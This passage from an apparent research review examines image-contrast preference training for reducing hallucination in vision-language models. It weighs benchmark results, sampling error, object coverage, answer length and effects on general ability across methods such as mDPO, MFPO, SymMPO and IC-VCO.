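| mDPO, Bunny-v1.0-3B | 40.3% | 27.0% | −13.3 |
| MFPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.9% | 13.4% | −8.5 |
| OPA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.7% | 13.0% | −1.7 |
| SymMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.1% | 19.5% | +1.4 |

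The image contrast helped most where training without it left the highest hallucination rate. This may be because good text pairs already remove many of the errors that an image loss would correct. The four methods differ in too many ways to confirm this, but the pattern is a reason not to expect a 13-point gain from adding an image loss to a strong text-only method.

### Sampling error and judges

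How much weight these differences can bear depends on the number of test questions. A rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 50% hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions, is $\sqrt{0.25/96}$, or 5.1 percentage points. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their rates has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 7.2 points. A difference of at least twice that, about 14 points, would arise by chance only about one time in twenty.

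| Benchmark | Questions or images | Typical rate | Standard error of one rate | Twice the standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 96 | 50% | 5.1 points | 14 points |
| Object HalBench | 300 | 25% | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| AMBER descriptions | 1,000 | 30% | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| HallusionBench, single prompts | 1,129 | 45% | 1.5 points | 4 points |

By this standard, the image loss has a clear effect on response-level CHAIR in the mDPO and MFPO ablations, as long as both MFPO runs used the same training order. On MMHal-Bench, the image loss lowered the hallucination rate by 11 points in mDPO and 4 in MFPO, and SymMPO's pair loss lowered it by 7.3, but none of these effects is clear.

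The thresholds are only approximate because both models answer the same questions, so the standard error depends on how many questions one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, Bunny hallucinated on about 14 fewer MMHal-Bench questions after mDPO than after DPO. If the two models' results differed on 20 questions, with mDPO better on 17 and worse on 3, the standard error of the difference would be 4.4 points and the improvement would be convincing. If they differed on 50 questions, with mDPO better on 32 and worse on 18, it would be 7.2 points and the improvement would be borderline. Publishing the results for each question would let readers make this calculation.

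The same method can produce a better or worse model depending on the order of the training examples and other random choices, and larger test sets wouldn't remove this variation. The published tables give one score per method, with no spread across repeated runs, so the true uncertainty is larger than the sampling error.

Model judges add further noise. The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 2.07 on MMHal-Bench in Jiang and colleagues' results, 2.19 in Wang and colleagues' and 2.26 in Liu and colleagues'. The spread of 0.19 is larger than the 0.17 that standard DPO added to Bunny's score. The differences could come from the judge, the way the model generated its answers, or both. Even within one team's results, a judge can systematically favour one style of answer.

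Wang and colleagues therefore also asked domain experts to compare Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench after DPO and after mDPO. The experts found mDPO's answer better or equally good in 89% of cases, and DPO's answer better in 11%. This supports the judge's overall ranking, but the 89% includes ties, so it overstates how often mDPO improved the answer. The experts also didn't compare mDPO with a version that lacked only the image loss, so their judgments reflect the combined effect of the image and anchor losses.

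### Later comparisons on the same data

Two later studies each trained models with standard DPO, mDPO and their own method on the same data. Liu and colleagues tested SymMPO on LLaVA-1.5. Deng and colleagues tested IC-VCO on two newer models, with both synthetic and edited images. Each cell below gives results for standard DPO, mDPO and the team's own method, in that order. Lower is better for CHAIR, and higher is better for the other metrics.

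| Model and data | Response-level CHAIR | AMBER accuracy | AMBER, object existence | AMBER, relations | HallusionBench overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Liu and colleagues* | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.9 / 19.9 / 19.5 | 71.3 / 80.6 / 82.6 | – | – | 40.2 / 42.8 / 44.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 15.4 / 20.9 / 20.4 | 69.2 / 83.8 / 84.9 | – | – | 39.5 / 39.9 / 44.6 |
| *Deng and colleagues* | | | | | |
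| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | – | – | 86.1 / 88.4 / 90.5 | 78.7 / 77.2 / 75.6 | 58.7 / 61.5 / 61.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | – | – | 92.5 / 92.6 / 92.7 | 76.2 / 74.6 / 70.5 | 60.5 / 60.3 / 63.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | – | – | 92.4 / 95.7 / 96.0 | 82.9 / 74.8 / 73.2 | 58.0 / 63.2 / 62.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, edited | – | – | 94.2 / 96.3 / 97.1 | 81.0 / 76.4 / 74.0 | 63.3 / 63.9 / 62.5 |

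In Liu and colleagues' comparison, mDPO did far better than DPO on AMBER's short questions but worse on Object HalBench. Wang and colleagues had found mDPO better than DPO on Object HalBench with the same 7B model. The most obvious difference between the two studies is the text pairs used for training. On Liu and colleagues' pairs, standard DPO cut response-level CHAIR from 56.5% to 12.9%, a much larger improvement than mDPO achieved on the Silkie pairs that Wang and colleagues used.

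Liu and colleagues suspect that mDPO and SymMPO did worse than DPO on Object HalBench because the captions used to build their training pairs miss fine visual detail. Such detail matters more for long descriptions than for short questions. However, standard DPO trained on the same answers, so poor captions don't explain why it did better. The DPO model might have mentioned fewer objects, which would lower its CHAIR score.

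SymMPO without its pair loss consists of standard DPO, the anchor losses and a small consistency term, and its response-level CHAIR is 18.1%. Most of the increase from 12.9% to 19.5% therefore occurs without the pair loss. The anchor may contribute, because it makes preferred answers more probable even when they contain wrong details. But it isn't a sufficient explanation, because removing only the anchor from SymMPO raised CHAIR to 21.6%.

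On AMBER, mDPO beat DPO for the 7B model by 9.3 points in accuracy but by only 3.7 in F1. DPO had raised F1 from 74.5 to 82.6 while accuracy stayed at about 71%. This can happen when a model starts answering either "yes" or "no" more often, so part of mDPO's lead in accuracy may come from a better balance between the two answers.

For the newer models, mDPO averaged 0.16 to 1.62 points higher than DPO over Deng and colleagues' five benchmarks in all four comparisons. It also did better on questions about whether objects exist, but it did worse on relations every time, by 1.6 to 8 points. With synthetic images, LLaVA-OneVision scored 76.0 on relations before training, 82.9 after DPO and 74.8 after mDPO, so the loss terms that mDPO adds to DPO cancelled the whole improvement.

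The anchor loss seems to cause more of the decline on relations than the image loss. SymMPO has an anchor but never compares one answer under two images, yet its relation scores were within 0.7 points of mDPO's in all four comparisons. S-VCO, which compares one answer under different images but has no anchor, scored between 79.1 and 81.7 on relations, higher than DPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and at most 1.9 points lower on LLaVA-OneVision. When Deng and colleagues removed the anchor losses from IC-VCO, its relation score rose from 70.5 to 73.6, but its attribute score fell from 82.2 to 77.8.

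The DPO baseline in this study is also unusually strong. For methods without symmetric losses, Deng and colleagues split each sample into two training examples, one for each image. The model is apparently trained on the same two answers twice, with the preference reversed for the second image, so it can't learn these preferences from the wording alone.

This makes the study a useful test of whether the image loss still helps once the text pairs require the image. Without its separate text loss, SymMPO mainly adds an anchor to the pairs that DPO uses, while mDPO adds an anchor and the image loss. The two methods' averages are nearly equal, and each leads in two of the four comparisons. The comparison isn't a perfect ablation, because the loss weights differ and SymMPO also has its consistency term, but it suggests that the image loss adds little when the data already contain each pair of answers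 in both orders.

### Questions with false premises

Questions with false premises test use of the image more specifically than hallucination rates do. In the example of the woman with the phone, one such question is "What colour is the bench?" The wording suggests that the answer is a colour, but the right answer is that there is no bench.

MMHal-Bench has twelve adversarial questions, which describe the image incorrectly. Bunny averaged 0.83 out of 6 on them before training, 1.50 after standard DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Wang and colleagues observed that the DPO model often accepted the incorrect description, while the mDPO model corrected it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Jiang and colleagues report scores of 1.08 before training and 3.67 after MFPO.

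These differences are large, though they come from only twelve questions. If most answers score close to 0 or 6, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.2. The gap of 2.67 between DPO and mDPO is more than twice that. The twelve questions account for about half of mDPO's lead over DPO on the whole benchmark and about half of MFPO's total improvement.

A model could also do well on such questions by habitually denying what they assume. If mDPO had taught Bunny to do this, its answers to ordinary questions would probably have got worse. Compared with DPO, its scores improved on five of the other seven question types and fell by only 0.17 on the remaining two, which is evidence against this explanation. A better control would ask what colour the bench is in two similar photographs, only one of which has a bench.

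It is also unclear how much of this improvement comes from the image loss. Wang and colleagues give scores by question type only for the untrained model, DPO and full mDPO, so the anchor may have contributed. Jiang and colleagues compare MFPO with the untrained model. They also list LLaVA-RLHF, which learned from a separate reward model without image preference pairs. It scored 1.83 with 7 billion parameters and 2.67 with 13 billion, so text-based training also seems able to produce some improvement here, though less than MFPO.

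### The same question with different images

Keeping the question fixed and changing the image tests dependence on the image more directly, because a model can't get every version right by repeating the same answer from its language prior. HallusionBench's per-question accuracy works this way.

| Model and data | Before training | Standard DPO | mDPO | SymMPO or IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Liu and colleagues* | | | | SymMPO |
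| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| *Deng and colleagues* | | | | IC-VCO |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | 25.9% | 27.9% | 31.4% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | 25.9% | 30.1% | 31.0% | 33.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | 25.0% | 31.7% | 36.9% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, edited | 25.0% | 37.9% | 37.5% | 36.0% |

For LLaVA-1.5, standard DPO did slightly better than mDPO and about as well as SymMPO, but all three scored lower than would be expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues' percentages fit a set of about 455 questions with roughly 2.5 versions each, so random yes-or-no answers would get every version right for at least 18% of the questions. A model that scores 4% or 7% must therefore often give the same answer even when a different image makes a different answer correct, and none of the three methods did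 much to change this.

The newer models score well above that level. With synthetic images, mDPO's per-question accuracy was 3.5 points higher than DPO's on one model and 5.3 points higher on the other. With edited images, the differences were only +0.9 and −0.4 points, and DPO did much better than it did with synthetic images. This fits the view that precise text pairs can replace much of what an image loss contributes. But the differences are not much larger than their standard errors, which are about three points if these scores are based on a similar number of questions.

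ViLP, the benchmark introduced in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, is a purer test of language priors. It has 300 questions with three images each. One image matches the answer the question suggests, and the other two make unlikely answers correct. For example, a question about the shape of a football comes with an image of a ring-shaped one. Each question also has an optional misleading hint before it.

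Answers are single words that a program checks against a list of synonyms, so no model judge is needed. Without seeing any images, GPT-4o scored 92.3% on the usual answers and 0% on the unusual ones. Blurring or pixelating the images also quickly lowered models' accuracy on the unusual answers. The score on the 600 unusual images is therefore a good measure of whether a model uses the image to override its prior.

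The paper compares several ways of training LLaVA-1.5-7B. HA-DPO uses text pairs in which GPT-4 has corrected hallucinations. In the "self-made pairs" row, standard DPO trains on the same generated images and questions as Image-DPO, but with pairs of answers instead of pairs of images.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unusual images, with hint | Usual images, with hint | Unusual images, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
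| Before training | 29.7% | 71.3% | 37.7% |
| RLHF-V's method and data | 29.5% | 75.0% | 36.3% |
| V-DPO | 29.5% | 72.7% | 37.8% |
| HA-DPO | 33.0% | 74.3% | 38.5% |
| Standard DPO, self-made pairs | 31.3% | 71.7% | 37.8% |
| Image-DPO | 34.2% | 75.0% | 39.3% |

RLHF-V's result suggests that a model can hallucinate less without depending more on the image. Jiang and colleagues used RLHF-V's human corrections, with no image loss, to cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level CHAIR from 53.6% to 21.9%. On ViLP, training on those corrections left accuracy on unusual images unchanged and raised it on usual ones. The two runs used different training code, so testing a single model on both benchmarks would make the case stronger.

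Image-DPO did best on unusual images, and its accuracy on the usual ones also rose, so it didn't merely learn to avoid expected answers. The false-premise questions can't rule that out. But Image-DPO answered only 17 more of the 600 unusual items correctly than standard DPO on self-made pairs, a difference of 2.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.7. It answered only seven more than HA-DPO, which has no image loss.

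Much of the improvement also depends on the hint. Image-DPO scored 4.5 points higher than the untrained model with the hint, but only 1.7 points higher without it. The hint lowered the untrained model's score by 8.0 points and the Image-DPO model's by 5.2. Ignoring misleading text is part of resisting a language prior, but it is different from seeing unusual objects more accurately.

Image-DPO produced its largest gain on another model, Cambrian-8B, whose score rose from 8.7% to 20.8%. But before training, Cambrian-8B had failed to follow the one-word format in 62% of cases, and many of those answers were otherwise correct, so learning the format alone would have raised its score. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which started at 35.3%, gained 2.8 points. Even after Image-DPO, both LLaVA-1.5 models got more than 60% of the unusual items wrong, whereas people got over 98% right.

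## What image rewards do to coverage, perception and general ability

A model can lower its hallucination rate by reading images more accurately or by saying less about them. As a caption for the photograph of the woman with the phone, "A woman is outdoors" names no false object, but it is a poor description. Preference training could also weaken abilities that hallucination benchmarks don't test, such as reading text in an image.

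### Object coverage

The most direct published check on omissions is AMBER's object coverage. If descriptions mention a share $v$ of the annotated objects and a share $c$ of their mentions are false, the number of false objects per annotated object is roughly

$$f = v\,\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The table applies this formula to the results of Wang and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues. The values are approximate because the benchmark averages over images.

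| Model and training | Coverage | Share of mentions that are false | False objects per 100 annotated objects | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wang and colleagues* | | | | |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B, before training | 75.6% | 9.8% | 8.2 | 64.9% |
| Standard DPO | 74.1% | 7.9% | 6.4 | 58.9% |
| mDPO | 67.4% | 4.9% | 3.5 | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 51.8% | 7.4% | 4.1 | 34.7% |
| Standard DPO | 55.1% | 6.5% | 3.8 | 34.5% |
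| mDPO | 52.4% | 4.4% | 2.4 | 24.5% |
| *Jiang and colleagues* | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 51.0% | 7.8% | 4.3 | 36.4% |
| MFPO | 55.7% | 4.1% | 2.4 | 22.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, before training | 61.7% | 9.1% | 6.2 | 50.2% |
| MFPO | 58.8% | 3.1% | 1.9 | 18.7% |

For Bunny, the loss of coverage amounts to about one in nine of the real objects the model used to name, though Wang and colleagues call the loss minor. Per 100 annotated objects, the mDPO model named 6.7 fewer real objects and 2.9 fewer false ones than the DPO model. About 30% of the mentions it dropped were therefore false, compared with 7.9% of all the DPO model's mentions. The mDPO model dropped false mentions disproportionately, but it still lost more than two true mentions for each false one. This pattern could come from better perception combined with more caution, or from caution alone if the model was already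 less sure of the objects it invented.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are more favourable. With mDPO, coverage stayed close to its starting value while false objects fell by about 40%. With MFPO, false objects fell by almost half even though coverage rose by 4.7 points, so the improvement can't have come from the model saying less. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, MFPO lowered coverage by 2.9 points, a small loss compared with the drop in the hallucination rate from 50.2% to 18.7%.

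Jiang and colleagues also report that coverage rose from 51.0% to 56.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. However, they list the same four AMBER scores for the untrained 13B model as for the untrained 7B model. The 13B baseline may therefore be a copy of the 7B results, which would make the gain meaningless.

Bunny and LLaVA-1.6 had the highest coverage before training, and both lost some of it, possibly because training pulls descriptions towards the length of the preferred answers. MFPO trains on human corrections that average only 64 words, so a model that starts with long descriptions would learn to write shorter ones.

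The image loss probably lowers coverage somewhat. mDPO's coverage was 6.7 points lower than standard DPO's on Bunny and 2.7 points lower on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The anchor loss could have contributed to those gaps, but when Yang and colleagues removed only the image loss from OPA-DPO, coverage was 2.8 points higher. This fits the concern that the image loss also penalizes statements that are still true of the damaged image. But text preferences can lower coverage even more, since AVES-DPO has no image loss and lowered it by almost ten points.

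Some comparisons also look less impressive when coverage is considered. Jiang and colleagues point out that LLaVA-1.5-7B with MFPO beats GPT-4V on five of eight measures. All five count false objects or the answers that contain them, so a model can improve on them by mentioning fewer objects. GPT-4V does better on coverage (67.1% against 55.7%) and on both MMHal-Bench measures.

### Answer length

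The papers on mDPO, SymMPO, IC-VCO and C²-DPO and the main paper on MFPO don't report average answer lengths, which would make these results much easier to interpret. Several of them also omit coverage. Liu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues use only AMBER's short questions, while Ko and colleagues test descriptions on AMBER but don't report coverage.

Their other AMBER scores still allow a rough estimate of how many objects each description names. Suppose each mention is false with probability $c$, independently of the others. A description that names $n$ objects then contains at least one false object with probability

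$$H = 1 - (1-c)^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\log(1-H)}{\log(1-c)}$$

For Qwen2-VL-2B, the formula gives about 7 objects before training, 12 after DPO without captions, 7 after DPO with captions and 6 after C²-DPO. The formula is crude because false objects tend to occur together. For Wang and colleagues' models, its results differ by up to 15% from the changes that coverage implies. The difference between 6 and 7 is therefore too small to interpret, but the increase from 7 to 12 is probably real.

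DPO without captions lowered the share of false mentions from 6.2% to 4.2%, but the hallucination rate, which is the share of descriptions containing an error, rose from 35.5% to 39.9%. Longer descriptions would also explain this result, because the model apparently made so many more statements that more descriptions contained an error, even though a smaller share of the statements were false. A comparison based only on the hallucination rate would favour the untrained model.

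### Attributes, comparisons and relations

Perception also includes recognizing objects' attributes and comparing objects. On MMHal-Bench, standard DPO lowered Bunny's score on attributes from 3.92 to 3.25 and on comparisons from 2.17 to 1.42. With mDPO, the scores were 3.08 and 2.00, slightly lower than with DPO on attributes but recovering most of the loss on comparisons. Each category has only twelve questions, so even the drop from 3.92 to 3.08 could be due to chance.

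Jiang and colleagues incorrectly state that MFPO improves every dimension of MMHal-Bench. In their own results, LLaVA-1.5-7B's comparison score fell from 2.58 to 2.42, and its counting score stayed at 2.25. The drop is only about two points in total over twelve answers, so it is not evidence of harm.

In Deng and colleagues' larger tests, mDPO did not generally score lower than DPO on attributes. On AMBER's attribute questions, it scored 2.2 to 3.4 points higher with LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. With LLaVA-OneVision, it scored 0.9 points lower using synthetic images and 0.1 points higher using edited ones.

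It is harder to judge whether mDPO makes models worse at seeing how objects relate. mDPO scored below DPO on AMBER's relation questions, but the gap mostly disappeared on CRPE, a multiple-choice benchmark that Deng and colleagues also used. On CRPE, mDPO's scores differed from DPO's by −0.5 to +2.1 points. A large loss of this ability should have lowered scores on both benchmarks. AMBER asks yes-or-no questions, so part of the drop there may come from a change in how readily the models say "yes".

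CRPE also tests object recognition, where standard DPO lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score from 92.0 to about 89.5. mDPO largely avoided this drop, with a score of 91.8 or 92.3, depending on the data.

### General tests of conversation and perception

The largest reported gain in general ability is MFPO's on LLaVA-Bench, where a judge, normally GPT-4, rates open answers.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Conversation | Captioning |
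|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| VLFeedback | 51.3 | 49.3 |
| Human preferences | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| RLHF-V | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| MFPO | 65.8 | 60.0 |

Two of the three text-based alternatives made the model worse, so preference training can reduce general ability without any image loss. RLHF-V uses the same human corrections as MFPO, and its gains were much smaller. But Jiang and colleagues don't include standard DPO, mDPO or MFPO without its image loss, so the anchor loss or the order of training could explain much of MFPO's lead. They also give no scores for LLaVA-Bench's third category, complex reasoning. Each category has a few dozen questions at most. Without answer lengths, we can't tell whether the judge simply preferred longer answers.

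Liu and colleagues' results on MMStar come from a fairer comparison, because they trained all three methods on the same data.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.3 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.1 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 |

DPO left the scores unchanged, and the methods that contrast images raised them by 0.9 to 2.1 points. Removing the pair loss from SymMPO on the 7B model lowered its score from 34.8 to 33.8, which is consistent with a small benefit from the contrast. But each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and random guessing among four options would score about 25. The safest conclusion is that image rewards did no visible harm here.

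Deng and colleagues used two tests focused on perception. BLINK covers 14 visual tasks, and R-Bench compares a model's accuracy on distorted images with its accuracy on the originals. Each cell lists the scores before training, after standard DPO, after mDPO and after IC-VCO, in that order.

| Model and data | BLINK | R-Bench, originals | R-Bench, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | 45.1 / 44.9 / 44.9 / 48.9 | 59.1 / 63.2 / 63.8 / 63.9 | 56.0 / 59.0 / 60.4 / 59.7 |
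| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | 45.1 / 44.7 / 45.7 / 49.4 | 59.1 / 61.3 / 65.8 / 64.7 | 56.0 / 57.6 / 60.0 / 60.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | 44.8 / 47.2 / 47.3 / 48.9 | 72.0 / 69.0 / 70.3 / 71.1 | 66.2 / 63.2 / 63.0 / 65.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, edited | 44.8 / 47.8 / 48.0 / 49.0 | 72.0 / 68.4 / 70.1 / 72.1 | 66.2 / 64.1 / 64.5 / 66.7 |

On BLINK, mDPO and DPO never differ by more than a point. IC-VCO does better, perhaps because of its practice with two images.

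On R-Bench, mDPO raised both scores for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and lowered both for LLaVA-OneVision. The image loss probably didn't cause the decline, because standard DPO lowered the scores by a similar amount, and mDPO matched or beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. The decline may have happened before preference training, since Deng and colleagues first fine-tuned every model on the preferred answers and don't report scores from that stage. LLaVA-OneVision was already the stronger model on R-Bench, so imitating imperfect answers could have hurt it more.

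### Hedging and useful guesses

A model can also avoid errors by being vague, for example by writing "a vehicle" instead of "a bus". None of these papers measures vagueness directly. The closest evidence is from OPA-DPO, whose LLaVA-1.5-7B model confirmed fewer of the objects in the image.

Image rewards could make a model worse at interpreting poor photographs, because a language prior is most useful when the image is hard to read. For example, "yellow" is usually a good guess for the color of a banana in a blurred photograph, but a model trained with image rewards may have learned to reject that guess when the image is damaged.

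R-Bench provides a partial test. If mDPO had this effect, the gap between its accuracy on original and distorted images should be wider than DPO's. The gap was 1.2 to 2.0 points wider in three of Deng and colleagues' comparisons and 0.8 points narrower in the fourth. The scores appear to rest on about 495 questions, so differences this small could easily be chance. The study's rejected images were also synthetic or edited rather than noisy or cropped. A proper test would run R-Bench on models trained with each kind of image damage.

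On clean images, Image-DPO's results on ViLP's usual images give no sign that image rewards make models abandon correct priors.

### When text preferences cause the loss

Ko and colleagues compare C²-DPO with several text-based methods on three general tests. RLAIF-V and TPO are earlier methods that train on text pairs labelled by AI models. ScienceQA contains school science questions, MM-Vet tests skills such as recognition and arithmetic in combination, and TextVQA requires reading text in images.

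| Training | Object HalBench, response level | ScienceQA | MM-Vet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLaVA-1.5-7B* | | | | |
| Before training | 52.7% | 66.8 | 31.0 | 58.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.8% | 68.2 | 29.9 | 55.1 |
| TPO | 5.6% | 67.1 | 25.7 | 55.3 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4% | 69.3 | 32.0 | 58.2 |
| DPO with captions | 5.9% | 69.4 | 33.4 | 58.2 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8% | 69.5 | 33.4 | 58.2 |
| *Qwen2-VL-2B* | | | | |
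| Before training | 16.1% | 76.9 | 49.9 | 78.2 |
| DPO without captions | 6.0% | 77.0 | 49.8 | 78.4 |
| DPO with captions | 2.5% | 77.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 |
| C²-DPO | 1.6% | 77.2 | 49.1 | 78.4 |

RLAIF-V and TPO nearly eliminated object hallucination on this benchmark, but both lost about three points on TextVQA, and TPO lost more than five on MM-Vet. On HallusionBench, RLAIF-V's accuracy per question fell from 46.9% to 35.4% in Ko and colleagues' results, and Liu and colleagues found its overall accuracy about five points below the untrained model's. An image loss can't have caused these declines, because neither method has one.

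A low hallucination rate doesn't require such losses in general ability, since DPO with captions reached a similar rate and kept or improved all three general scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lighter training may help explain the difference, because a model that changes less is less likely to lose other skills. Ko and colleagues make one pass over the data with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, while Wang and colleagues make three passes with a learning rate five times as high.

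C²-DPO barely improved on the general scores of DPO with captions. Qwen2-VL-2B ended 0.8 points below its original MM-Vet score, a negligible drop on a benchmark with only 218 questions. The results also provide little evidence about image losses, because the version in the table removes the caption rather than the image.

### Long conversations, text-only tasks and users' judgement

These benchmarks mostly consist of single questions about single images. Even LLaVA-Bench's conversation category consists of separate questions. In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it conditions on, so mentioning an object that isn't in the image in its first answer can make further false statements more likely. An image reward on single answers might prevent the first error, but it doesn't train the model to correct one that is already in the conversation.

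People also use vision-language models without images, and an image loss could harm performance on these text-only tasks. S-VCO, for instance, directly rewards the model for making a right answer less likely without an image than with the matching image. The model could overgeneralize from this and become less likely to answer ordinary text questions.

Ko and colleagues ran a text-only experiment, but on a separate language model, Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B. They treated the question as the context and removed it to create the degraded input. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, the model's win rate was 27.4% after DPO and 29.7% after C²-DPO, or 24.1% and 25.9% when corrected for answer length. This suggests that the C²-DPO loss can help a text-only model, but it doesn't show that a vision-language model keeps its text skills after training with an image reward. The length correction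 would be just as useful on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench, where a judge may reward longer answers.

There is even less evidence about what users prefer. Wang and colleagues' experts favoured mDPO over DPO, but they compared answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions, not the long descriptions in which Bunny lost coverage. Someone who wants a short caption may not mind if the model leaves out some objects, but a blind person asking what is in a room may need to know about them. A useful study would let both groups choose between a fuller description with an occasional error and a shorter one without errors.
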